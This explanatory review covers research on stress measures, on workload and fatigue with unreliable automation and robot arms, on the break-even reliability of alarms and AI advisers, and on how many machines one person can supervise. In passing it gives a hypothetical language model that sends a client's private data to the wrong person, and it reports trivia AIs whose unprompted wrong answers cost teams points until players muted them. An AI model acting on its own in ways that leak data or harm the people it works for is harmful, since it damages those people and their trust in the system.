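Many studies of stress measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. If four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. For intervals of 800, 810, 800 and 805 milliseconds, it is about 9 milliseconds. Real recordings run for minutes. Higher values usually mean a person is more relaxed.

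*Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* notes that researchers use heart rate variability to assess workload, stress and bodily arousal. A lower value therefore does not prove that the machine is causing harmful stress. When Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, projected instructions onto a shared worktable, participants showed more bodily arousal, but they also worked faster and rated the experience more highly. Biton and colleagues interpret this as engagement.

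Pupil size is similarly hard to interpret, because pupils widen with emotion and in dim light as well as with mental effort. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. A narrower pupil could therefore mean that the task had become easier, or that the player had stopped trying because it was too hard.

### Slower decisions but similar ratings

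The largest of these experiments to vary reliability found no clear effect on rated workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover it, and hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms. An automated adviser recommended one of the two. It gave accurate information and the right recommendation in 65% of missions for half the participants and in 90% for the other half. Participants also had to judge the adviser's information, and they learned the right answers after each mission.

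| | 65% reliable adviser | 90% reliable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Right advice accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 93% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 3.14 |

The difference in rated workload was not significant (p = 0.10), but reliability may still have had an effect. The published statistics imply that the groups' average ratings differed by about 3.5 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true difference could be zero or nearly 8 points.

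The ratings also don't measure the extra time. An extra 2.9 seconds on each of 120 missions adds almost six minutes, or about 20% more time spent on decisions. Two people who work equally hard may give the same workload rating even if one has to work for longer, but over a whole shift the extra work may matter for fatigue.

Making the advice easier to check lowered rated workload. Half the participants in each group saw how the adviser had calculated its scores, including which hazards it had taken into account. They took 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 18.0 for the other participants, and rated their workload at 53.0, compared with 57.6. They also accepted correct advice about as often from the less reliable adviser as from the more reliable one. The difference in workload between the displays was not much larger than the uncertain difference between the advisers, so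 the experiment doesn't show that the display mattered more than reliability. But it does show that the burden of an unreliable adviser depends partly on how long its advice takes to check.

Gegoff and colleagues note that earlier studies commonly found lower workload with more reliable automation, but their own study did not replicate this. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, an experiment with programs that assist drivers, found no significant difference in rated workload between two levels of reliability.

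The results probably differ partly because some people had more time to spare. Participants in the vehicle experiment had a single task and up to 60 seconds for each decision, and on average they used less than a third of that time. They could deal with worse advice by taking a few seconds longer. A drone operator who is also steering doesn't have that spare time, and must either work harder or neglect part of the job.

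Another reason is that people can stop checking when their other work becomes harder, as they did in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. If half the operators check every mark and rate their workload 10 points higher than with a good detector, while the other half ignore the detector and rate their workload 10 points lower, the average does not change.

Rated workload might therefore stay the same in a very easy task, where people have time to check, and in a very hard one, where they give up checking, but rise in tasks of moderate difficulty. Testing this hypothesis would require recording both how often people check and how demanding they find the work. The workload ratings of the military aviators described earlier also barely changed, however long they left the automation on.

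### Working beside an unreliable robot

The clearest evidence of extra workload comes from physical tasks that people share with a robot. This may be because they cannot ignore the robot in the way that a drone operator can ignore a detector.

In *Physiological and perceptual consequences of trust in collaborative robots*, Hopko, Mehta and Pagilla (2023) had men and women polish a metal surface with a reliable and an unreliable robot arm, both when rested and when mentally tired. The unreliable robot increased their workload and fatigue, and made them slower and less accurate, though no less consistent. Hopko and colleagues attribute these losses to the operators' own behaviour, so they were in addition to any direct effect of the robot's faults on the work.

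The heart measurements are harder to interpret. The unreliable robot increased activity in both the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and the parasympathetic system, which helps it rest. A simple stress response would normally raise the first and lower the second. The measurements show that the body responded to the robot's errors, but a factory could not use them to measure stress.

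Brain imaging has the same limitation. Texas A&M Engineering's *Tracking trust in human robot work interactions* (2022) describes work by the same laboratory. Brain regions that were well connected when a robot behaved reliably became less connected when it was faulty, especially when the robot had more autonomy. But the brain signals that distinguished a faulty robot from a normal one differed from those that distinguished people who trusted the robot from people who did not. Even if the signals had matched, the study's 16 participants would be too few to build a monitoring system on.

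The kind of error matters as well as the number. Biton and colleagues had 80 students do two tasks with a robot arm. In one, they took turns to build a tower of wooden blocks. In the other, they steered a ball along a path together, with the student controlling one direction and the robot the other. The researchers introduced three kinds of error:

| Error | What happened | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
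| Robot failure | The robot stopped and reported a fault | People thought it less reliable, and their bodily response lasted beyond the event |
| Communication error | Information about the robot was late, incomplete or contradictory | Moderate rise in stress measures, higher mental workload |
| Motion error | The robot made a safe but unexpected movement | Largest rise in stress measures, largest fall in perceived safety |

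An unexpected movement near someone's hands is more stressful than a late message. A late or contradictory message adds mental work because the person has to figure out what the robot is doing. Biton and colleagues suggest that the long bodily response to a robot failure reflects a slow recovery of trust, but people may instead have been annoyed or still dealing with the fault.

The results are preliminary and the paper gives no effect sizes, so we cannot tell whether the stress was large enough to matter. All the students experienced all the errors, and the experiment did not compare rare errors with frequent ones. It therefore does not show whether people get used to a robot that often stops or find each stop more irritating than the last.

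### Whether errors cause fatigue

A machine's errors may make people tired, but people who are already tired may also respond differently to the errors. If a factory found that its most tired workers had the most trouble with the robot, that would not show which caused the other. Time of day could also cause both. At dusk, a drone operator may be tired because a shift is nearly over, and the detector may make more errors because the light is poor.

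To find out whether errors cause fatigue, researchers have to vary the errors while keeping the length and difficulty of the work the same, and measure fatigue before and after. For example, if fatigue rises from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale after two hours with a reliable robot, and from 2 to 5 with an unreliable one, the errors account for one point of the three-point rise and the work itself accounts for the other two. Without the reliable robot for comparison, researchers might attribute all three points to the errors.

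Hopko and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, since they varied the robot's reliability and found more fatigue with the unreliable robot. However, a single run of the polishing task takes only about a minute, so the result concerns short periods of work and may not apply to eight hours with the same robot. Over that time, workers might become exhausted, or they might learn the robot's faults and find it easier to work with.

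None of the other experiments both varied reliability and measured fatigue. Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability in sessions of two and a half hours but did not measure fatigue. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured fatigue every three minutes in sessions of almost four hours, including training, but the automation was 80% reliable for every participant.

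In an American army study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), 22 military drone operators flew a 60-minute simulated mission with a target detector that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The operators rated their fatigue before and after the mission, and their workload after it. But the study was about trust, and the published results do not compare the two groups' fatigue or workload.

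Some indirect evidence links workload and fatigue. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, people who reported a higher workload also tended to report more fatigue, and each person's fatigue tended to rise with their workload. This could be because hard work tires people, as is usually assumed, or equally because tired people find the same work harder. Having the automation do more of the work did not significantly reduce fatigue.

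The claim that frequent errors tire people is therefore plausible but poorly tested. None of these experiments had people work with the machine for a full working day, and the direct evidence is even weaker for advice that people can ignore, such as a detector's marks.

### Whether tired people respond differently to errors

There is more evidence on the second question. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) point out in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* that people can perceive the same change in a robot differently depending on their own state.

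Griffiths and colleagues tested whether an operator's state predicts how well they step in when automation fails. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three 30-minute periods. Half had automation that moved aircraft out of each other's way. The other half had a simpler aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, but the students had to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which students had to notice and resolve themselves.

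Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the two ratings before each failure with that student's average. This avoids the common problem that some people give high ratings to everything.

The table shows how a one-point rise affected the odds that a student would resolve a missed conflict. The last column applies the result to a hypothetical student who normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts.

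| Rating one point above the student's own average | Change in odds | New chance of resolving the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 57% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 63% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 76% |

Students who were more tired than others also did somewhat worse. None of these ratings predicted how quickly students acted in the conflicts they resolved, except that students with the simpler aid were slower when their workload was higher than usual.

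The result for trust is surprising, because people who trust a machine more might watch it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust rose when students felt able to predict what the automation would do, including when it would fail. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and others, by contrast, people whose trust had risen took longer to step in. A rise in fatigue made people in that experiment faster if they were not very tired to begin with, and workload had no effect. The new experiment did not replicate any of these findings for the same kind of automation.

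The two experiments used similar students and the same air traffic task, but in the newer one people first spent an hour judging whether pairs of aircraft would collide. This group reported more fatigue and higher workload than the earlier group, which may have made the harm from both easier to detect. The researchers also did not control how tired people were, so something else that changed during the session, such as boredom, could have affected both the fatigue ratings and performance. Until someone resolves the disagreement between the experiments, it would be premature to build a system that takes over work whenever an operator reports being tired.

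The army study suggests that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a machine's quality. The operators came to the simulator in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours that began with physical training at about 5:30 a.m. The groups with the 90% and 70% accurate detectors hardly differed on the two main trust questionnaires. But they did differ in how strongly they agreed that they believed the system instead of themselves when they were uncertain. Among operators who reported little fatigue, agreement was 0.41 points higher with the 90% accurate detector. The gap was 1.38 points at medium fatigue and 5.02 points at high fatigue.

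This is weak evidence for such a striking pattern. The researchers had planned for 34 operators but recruited only 22 because of the pandemic. They divided these operators by two detectors and three levels of fatigue, which left fewer than four people in each combination on average. They also used fatigue ratings from after the mission. An operator may have been tired from spending an hour checking false alarms, in which case the detector's errors caused the fatigue, and the fatigue did not alter the response to them.

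Wilson and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in 2011 that sleep-deprived people were more sensitive to failures when deciding whether to use a decision aid. In a 2019 simulation by Wohleber and others, people supervising several drones depended less on unreliable automation as they became tired. But other research has found that fatigue makes people depend on automation more.

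Evidence about workload is similarly divided. Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, had people play a memory game with a robot whose help was wrong either 3% or 50% of the time. People whose pupils indicated a higher mental load trusted the robot less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, found the reverse among 54 people who built pyramids of blocks with a robot arm. The researchers made the task harder by having people work from camera images instead of looking directly at the blocks, and people trusted the robot more in the hardest version.

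In the pyramid task, the robot could place blocks automatically, so it was most useful when people could not see well enough to place them easily. In the memory game, players had to remember the cards while talking to the robot and deciding whether to believe it. Pressure may raise trust when the machine takes over the hard part of a task, and lower it when dealing with the machine adds to the difficulty.

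Wilson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for fatigue. Tired people try to save effort, so they may prefer to do a task without a machine's help if the added work of supervising it is burdensome. For example, a tired drone operator might ignore a detector whose marks take a long time to check. The same wish to save effort could also make people rely on a machine too much, if accepting its output is easier than doing the work. A tired office worker might send a client a language model's draft without reading it.

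## How reliable an alarm or adviser must be to help

If checking a detector's marks takes a drone operator away from the search, the operator may find fewer vehicles with the detector than without it. Researchers often put the break-even reliability, below which people do worse with the machine than without it, at about 70%. That figure is an average from a small group of experiments, and the break-even reliability for a particular job may be much higher or lower.

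### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon published the figure in 2007, in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. They pooled experiments in which a machine helped people judge a situation, such as whether a system had failed. Rein and colleagues list the four conditions that an experiment had to meet:

- People could see all the information that the machine used.
- The researchers compared people using an imperfect machine with people working without one.
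- They reported enough detail to calculate the machine's reliability.
- People knew from training or a warning that the machine could be wrong.

The first condition excludes machines that detect things people cannot see, like the one in the simulated glass factory. The fourth excludes people who think the machine is perfect, for whom the break-even reliability is probably higher.

According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, 20 studies met the conditions. Rein and colleagues give the number as 16 without explaining the difference, but the eight studies they name as later dropped and the nine they say they kept add up to 17. The discrepancy does not affect the threshold, because Wickens and Dixon calculated it from the 35 separate comparisons in these studies.

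They scored each comparison like this:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| +1 | People did significantly better with the machine than without it |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | People did significantly worse with the machine |
| +2 or −2 | People did significantly better or worse than with another version of the machine that had itself scored +1 or −1 |

Suppose people did significantly worse with an 80% reliable alarm than with none, and significantly worse still with a 60% reliable one. The 80% reliable alarm would score −1 and the 60% reliable alarm −2.

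Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores, which rose with the machine's reliability. The line crossed zero, the break-even point, at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). The interval shows the uncertainty in the average break-even point, not how much that point varies between tasks.

A weakness of this method is that statistical significance depends on the number of participants. The same small benefit might score 1 in an experiment with 200 people and 0 in one with 20.

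### The reanalysis

Rein and colleagues avoided this problem by using Cohen's d, a measure of the size of an effect much like Hedges' g. They dropped studies that had no proper comparison with people working alone or reported too little detail, and added three others. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the best-fitting line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

At 60% reliability, d is −0.37, so the average person with the machine would do worse than about 65% of people without it. At 80% reliability, d is 1.05, and the average person with the machine would do better than about 85% of people without it. The line crosses zero at 65% reliability, where the machine would make no difference on average.

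This looks close to the original 70%, but the estimate is very uncertain. Rein and colleagues recalculated the line a million times, each time drawing 34 comparisons at random from the originals, with repeats allowed. In 95% of these samples, the crossing point was between 39% and 72%. Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in d.

The individual results show why. The table groups them by task, with a range where a study made several comparisons at the same reliability.

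| Task | Other tasks at the same time? | Effect of the machine (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a gauge while tracking a target | Yes | 60%: −2.37 to +0.37 |
| Controlling a drone | Yes | 64%: −0.78 to −0.42; 80%: −0.33 to −0.02 |
| Air traffic control | Yes | 67%: +0.07; 75%: +0.49 |
| Flying a helicopter | Yes | 70%: 0 to +0.97 |
| Flying a simulated aircraft | Yes | 88%: 0 |
| Visual search, first study | No | 67%: +2.89 to +3.23 |
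| Avoiding collisions in a car | No | 71%: +1.07; 96%: +1.69 |
| Visual search, second study | No | 75%: +1.02 to +1.84; 95%: +5.78 to +6.46 |
| Identifying friends and enemies in combat | No | 75%: +0.75; 88%: +1.59 |
| Screening baggage | No | 78%: +0.61 to +2.46 |
| Detecting conflicts between aircraft | No | 83%: +0.13 to +1.06 |
| Detecting signals on an artificial display | No | 95%: +0.43 to +0.50; 98%: +0.72 to +0.89 |

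All nine results below zero came from the first two studies, the gauge and drone experiments described earlier. The same research group ran both, with similar tasks. Without those nine results, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

These two studies were also the only ones that tested machines less than 67% reliable. We therefore cannot tell whether people did badly because the machines were poor or because these particular tasks were hard to combine with checking a machine. The original analysis found significant harm in five studies, but Rein and colleagues dropped three of those because they did not directly compare people using the machine with people working alone.

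Rein and colleagues also found no threshold for positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Neither positive predictive value nor the hit rate was reliably related to how much the machine helped. Machines with higher false alarm rates seemed to help less, but this relationship reversed when the researchers removed four extreme results.

### The person's own accuracy

A machine that is right 70% of the time is more useful to someone who would otherwise be right 55% of the time than to someone who would be right 95% of the time. How much more useful it is depends on how people combine the machine's judgment with their own.

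Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared several strategies for using a decision aid. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with the help of an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers measured how well each person did without the aid, then calculated how well that person would do with it under each strategy.

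One of the least efficient strategies is to toss a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree. The team's accuracy is then the average of the two members' accuracies. Another is to side with the aid in a share of disagreements equal to its reliability. If the aid's reliability is R and the person's accuracy is P, the team is right in this share of cases:

R × R + (1 − R) × P = P + R × (R − P)

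Under both strategies, the team does better than the person alone only if the machine's reliability (R) is above the break-even point, which is the person's own accuracy (P).

The best possible strategy gives more weight to whichever member has the stronger evidence in each case. If their errors are independent, the team's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart is

d′ of team = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

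With this strategy, any aid that is better than guessing helps at least a little. The table shows what a 70% reliable aid would do for three people, if the two answers are equally common and neither the person nor the aid favours one.

| Person alone | With the aid, tossing a coin | With the aid, best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62.5% | 71% |
| 80% | 75% | 84% |
| 95% | 82.5% | 96% |

The participants' actual performance was closest to the two least efficient strategies. This suggests that a machine less accurate than its user is likely to do harm, even though an ideal user could benefit from it, but it does not prove that people use those strategies. Rein and colleagues raise the same concern about air traffic controllers. Most participants in the pooled experiments were not experts, so they had much room to improve. Controllers are already so accurate that a machine with 80% or even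 90% reliability might make them worse.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI with 60% to 70% accuracy should not be dismissed as unsafe. In its example, a researcher identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant identifies 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss a hazard only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so together they find 94%. A tired researcher who finds only 50% alone would find 85% with the assistant's help.

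This calculation shows that a machine weaker than its user can help, but it assumes that the researcher acts on everything the AI correctly finds. It also leaves out false alarms. If the researcher and the AI each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items, and the team acted on every flag, it would wrongly flag 19% of them.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) examined three existing sets of human judgments, about images, emotions in video clips and future events. Three people were all wrong about the same item 2.7 to 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In the hazard example, if the AI found only hazards the researcher had already found, the pair would still find just 80%.

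### A 59% reliable adviser that helped

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that AI advisers helped greatly even with reliability well below 70%. They ran trivia tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players worked with AI programs. For one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer without AI help. They then saw answers from two AI programs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

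| Answers | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Players' final answers | 81.7% |

(The text of the paper describes the players' first answers as right only slightly more than a third of the time, which does not match its own results table. The benefit is large with either figure.)

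The players did better than they would have by always picking the better of the two AI answers. The AIs rarely misled the players, who kept their own right answers 98% of the time. In 5.5% of cases they reached the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had started with it, perhaps because the explanations gave them new ideas.

A reliability of 59% is far better than chance for a program that answers trivia questions, but only slightly better than chance for an alarm when faults are present half the time. An alarm that sounds at random would then be right in half of all cases, while a program that names people or places at random would almost never be right. The program's wrong answers are also easier to reject if they do not fit the clues. The 70% threshold came from experiments with alarms and other diagnostic aids, so there is little reason to apply it to a program that answers open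 questions.

The conditions also favoured the team. The players had no other task, and the question writers chose questions to draw on the different strengths of people and AI. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second chance to think. However, when players changed a wrong answer, they usually adopted one from an AI, so the second chance is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

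### Other tasks and the kind of error

The pooled experiments suggest that competing tasks raise the break-even reliability. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, they did better with the machine. In the drone study, where people had several tasks, the average effect was −0.58 with a 64% reliable alert and −0.18 with an 80% reliable one. A straight line through these two averages would reach zero, the break-even point, at about 87%. This is a rough estimate from a small study, and neither result at 80% was statistically significant, but it shows how far the break-even reliability for one task may be from the average.

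People could avoid some of this harm if they stopped using a machine once it became worse than having none, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on it. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% reliability, although the analysis they cite gave 70%, so even specialists use the number loosely.

Whether an aid helps also depends on its mix of false alarms and misses. In the gauge experiment, two aids were equally reliable, but the one that gave false alarms had effects of −2.23 and −2.37, while the one that missed failures had effects of −1.01 and +0.37. The first was clearly harmful and the second may not have been, so no single break-even reliability could apply to both.

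Avoiding false alarms is not always the best design choice. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, described earlier, pilots did better with the cockpit alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. But Wickens and Colcombe also cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person and an alarm together did better than the person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low.

### The cost of a wrong action

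A drone might turn its camera towards every object that the detector marks. Suppose that turning to a real vehicle saves the operator 10 seconds of searching, while turning to a shadow wastes 30 seconds. The automatic camera then saves time only if more than 75% of the marks are right. The general rule is

break-even accuracy = L / (1 + L)

where L is the loss from a wrong action divided by the gain from a right one. In this example, L is 3.

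| Loss from a wrong action | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half the gain from a right one | 33% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| Twice the gain | 67% |
| Nine times the gain | 90% |

Beaumaster and Schrater tested this rule with simulated teams of computer programs. A program guessed its teammates' goals or abilities and acted on those guesses. They varied how often the guesses were right and how much damage a wrong guess did, and compared the results with a team that did not act on guesses.

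In one simulation, a program assigned workers to tasks without knowing their preferences. The break-even accuracy was 66% when a wrong assignment only wasted a turn, and 78% when it put the worker out of action for several turns. In a simulated search for food, the break-even accuracy rose from 32% to 64% as the penalty for a failed attempt increased. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, it was 62% when the team could make several mistakes before losing, and 85% when one mistake ended the game.

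The severity of the penalty for putting the worker out of action did not affect the break-even accuracy when the program's errors could not cause that outcome. For instance, if the program confused two preferences that led to the same type of task, the break-even accuracy was 26% however severe the penalty was. Some programs that had learned to guess preferences were right only 42% to 53% of the time, but they still improved the team's results in 33 of 35 tests because they almost never made the kind of error that could put the worker out of action.

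No people took part in these simulations, so the percentages do not apply to human-machine teams. People can check advice before acting on it, and they may get tired or stop paying attention. But the reason the threshold moved applies equally to teams that include people. An office may benefit from a language model that often gets the wording of a report wrong, but be worse off with one that occasionally sends a client's private data to the wrong person.

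On another type of question in the trivia tournament, the AIs could answer without asking the players. A wrong answer could lose points and always stopped the team from trying again, but players could prevent this by muting an AI. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more on these questions by muting their AIs at some point than they would have by leaving them on. AIs that were useful as advisers could therefore be harmful when they answered on their own.

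### Better than the person, worse than the machine

So far, break-even has meant that the team does as well as the person alone. If the machine could do the whole job, there is a second reliability threshold, above which adding the person makes performance worse than the machine's alone.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, described at the start, shows that many teams fall between the two thresholds. In experiments where the AI was more accurate than the person, teams did worse than the AI alone but much better than people alone (g = 0.74).

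Teams did worse than their stronger member when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better when creating something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), though this gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks let each member do a different part of the work, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI both made the whole decision.

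The results for newer AI systems are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies:

| | Meta-analysis of 2024 | Update of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the stronger member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first figure in the update comes from 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only 171 results measured the AI alone and could be used for the second. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Across studies, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this correlation does not prove that dividing the work was the cause.

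*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 result was too pessimistic because people in most of the experiments never learned whether they had been right. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, teams tended to do better relative to their stronger member if people got this feedback. This is plausible, since people need feedback to discover when they are better than the machine, but the studies may also have differed in other ways.

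Using the machine better may help only up to a point. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model of people who treat an AI's advice as new information even when it partly repeats what they already know. In the model, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with such a person. This happens as soon as the AI is better than the person if the two have mostly the same information, and later if they share less. Training people to recognise repeated information would also delay it.

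### Estimating the figure for a particular team

An organisation can estimate its own break-even reliability in five steps:

1. Define what counts as a case, and decide how much each type of error costs. Leave out cases so easy that nobody would need help with them.
2. Measure how well people do without the machine, including on the other tasks they normally do at the same time.
3. Run the machine alone on the same cases. Record its false alarms and misses separately, and note how often it is right where people are wrong.
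4. Predict the team's accuracy under the coin-toss and best strategies. If the team would do worse than the person under the first and better under the second, the result depends on how people use the machine, and only a test can settle it.
5. Have people work with versions of the machine at three or more levels of reliability, keeping the same mix of errors. Find the level at which their overall score equals their score without it.

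Suppose a group of drone operators gets these average scores, which combine the vehicles they find with how well they steer:

| | No detector | 65% reliable | 75% reliable | 85% reliable | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 80 | 76 | 81 | 86 | 73% |
| Busy periods | 70 | 61 | 66 | 71 | 83% |

In quiet periods, the detector lowers operators' scores by 4 points at 65% reliability and raises them by 1 point at 75%. The score rises by half a point for each percentage point of reliability, so the break-even reliability is 65 + 4 / 0.5 = 73%. The same calculation for busy periods gives 83%. A detector that is 78% reliable would therefore help these operators in quiet periods but hurt them in busy ones.

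The estimate needs a confidence interval, which the organisation can get by resampling its operators, as Rein and colleagues resampled their comparisons. With only a few operators, the interval may be so wide that it makes sense to collect more data. The organisation should repeat the estimate if the operators' skills, their other tasks or the costs of errors change.

### Misusing the 70% rule

A 70% pass mark would have been wrong in several of the cases above. The trivia advisers helped but would have failed, while the drone alert, at 80% reliability, would have passed without showing any benefit. Where vehicles are rare, even a useless detector that never marks anything can pass. As with the Conflict Probe, whether a machine passes can also depend on when the engineers count its silence as correct.

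Other figures of about 70% measure different things. In the glass factory, trust grew when the machine's accuracy was above roughly 70%. In Schuler's pooled studies, people followed alerts blindly more often than they checked them when more than about 70% of the alerts were true. People may therefore trust a 75% reliable machine more each day and stop checking its alerts, while doing worse than they would without it.

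## When one person supervises several machines

A factory worker who looks after several robot arms needs to know how many times they fail per hour, as well as what share of their work is right. An arm that fetches the right part 95% of the time fails three times an hour if it fetches 60 parts, and six times if it fetches 120. The faster arm needs twice as many repairs at the same accuracy.

In each hour, repairs keep the worker busy for

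number of machines × failures per hour × minutes per repair

Suppose the worker supervises four arms and each repair takes two minutes. If each arm fails three times an hour, repairs take 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 minutes of every hour. If each fails six times, they take 48 minutes. That still leaves 12 minutes free, but an arm that stops while the worker is repairing another has to wait. A simple queue formula estimates how long:

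average wait = repair time × b / (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the worker is busy. When the failure rate doubles and raises b from 40% to 80%, the average wait grows sixfold, from 1.3 minutes to 8.

The formula overstates waits when there are few machines, because it assumes an unlimited number that can fail. With four arms, no more than three can be ahead of another in the queue, and an arm that has already stopped cannot fail again. The last column of the table allows for this. Both estimates assume that failures happen at random and that repair times vary widely around two minutes.

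| Failures per arm per hour | Time spent on repairs | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, four arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 min (40%) | 1.3 min | 0.7 min |
| 4.5 | 36 min (60%) | 3.0 min | 1.3 min |
| 6 | 48 min (80%) | 8.0 min | 2.1 min |
| 7 | 56 min (93%) | 28.0 min | 3.1 min |

Even with only four arms, doubling the failures from three to six an hour almost triples the average wait. There are also twice as many waits, so the total time the arms spend waiting rises from about 9 minutes an hour to about 51.

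### How many robots one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. If each repair takes 2 minutes and arms never have to wait for the worker, an arm that fails three times an hour works for 18 minutes between repairs, so its fan-out is (18 + 2) / 2 = 10. An arm that fails six times an hour has a fan-out of 5. Ten of the first kind or five of the second would keep the worker busy all the time, so fan-out is an upper limit and a poor target for staffing.

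A factory could raise the fan-out by slowing the arms, since they would fail less often per hour, but it would also make fewer parts. Olsen and Goodrich therefore treat fan-out as a measure to use alongside the team's performance.

The time per repair also depends on how many robots there are. When people switch to another robot, they first have to work out what it was doing and what went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the main limit on fan-out, and that it gets worse as the number of robots grows. In the example with six failures an hour, an extra 30 seconds per repair would make repairs take the whole hour instead of 48 minutes.

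Distrust can also lower fan-out, because people who do not trust a robot intervene sooner and so spend more time on it, even if it fails no more often. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that fan-out assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. A robot arm that stops for a nonexistent obstacle still takes up the worker's time, so a count of failures should include such stops.

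Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 4 minutes would cut the fan-out from 10 to 4 for the arm that works for 18 minutes between two-minute repairs.

They measured waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four drones on simulated strike missions and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped people manage the schedule. Most of the delay came from people not noticing that a drone needed them. This accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even with the time spent solving the problems included in the total. The queue formula leaves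 this delay out because it assumes the person knows about every failure immediately.

One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but a tool meant to reduce workload may distract people from the machines they supervise.

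Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. The range is wide partly because most studies combined monitoring with intervening, and interventions vary greatly in length. In the paper's own study, 24 people therefore monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University gives the result as five vehicles per person. The number would probably be lower for someone who also had to fix problems.

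### The 70% limit on busy time

A common rule is that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. (This figure is unrelated to the break-even reliability of about 70%.) Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier sources for the rule, the oldest a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, but their experiment did not test it.

According to the queue formula, waits grow at an increasing rate as the worker gets busier, with no sudden change at 70%. With two-minute repairs, the average wait is 3.0 minutes when the worker is busy 60% of the time, 4.7 minutes at 70% and 8.0 minutes at 80%.

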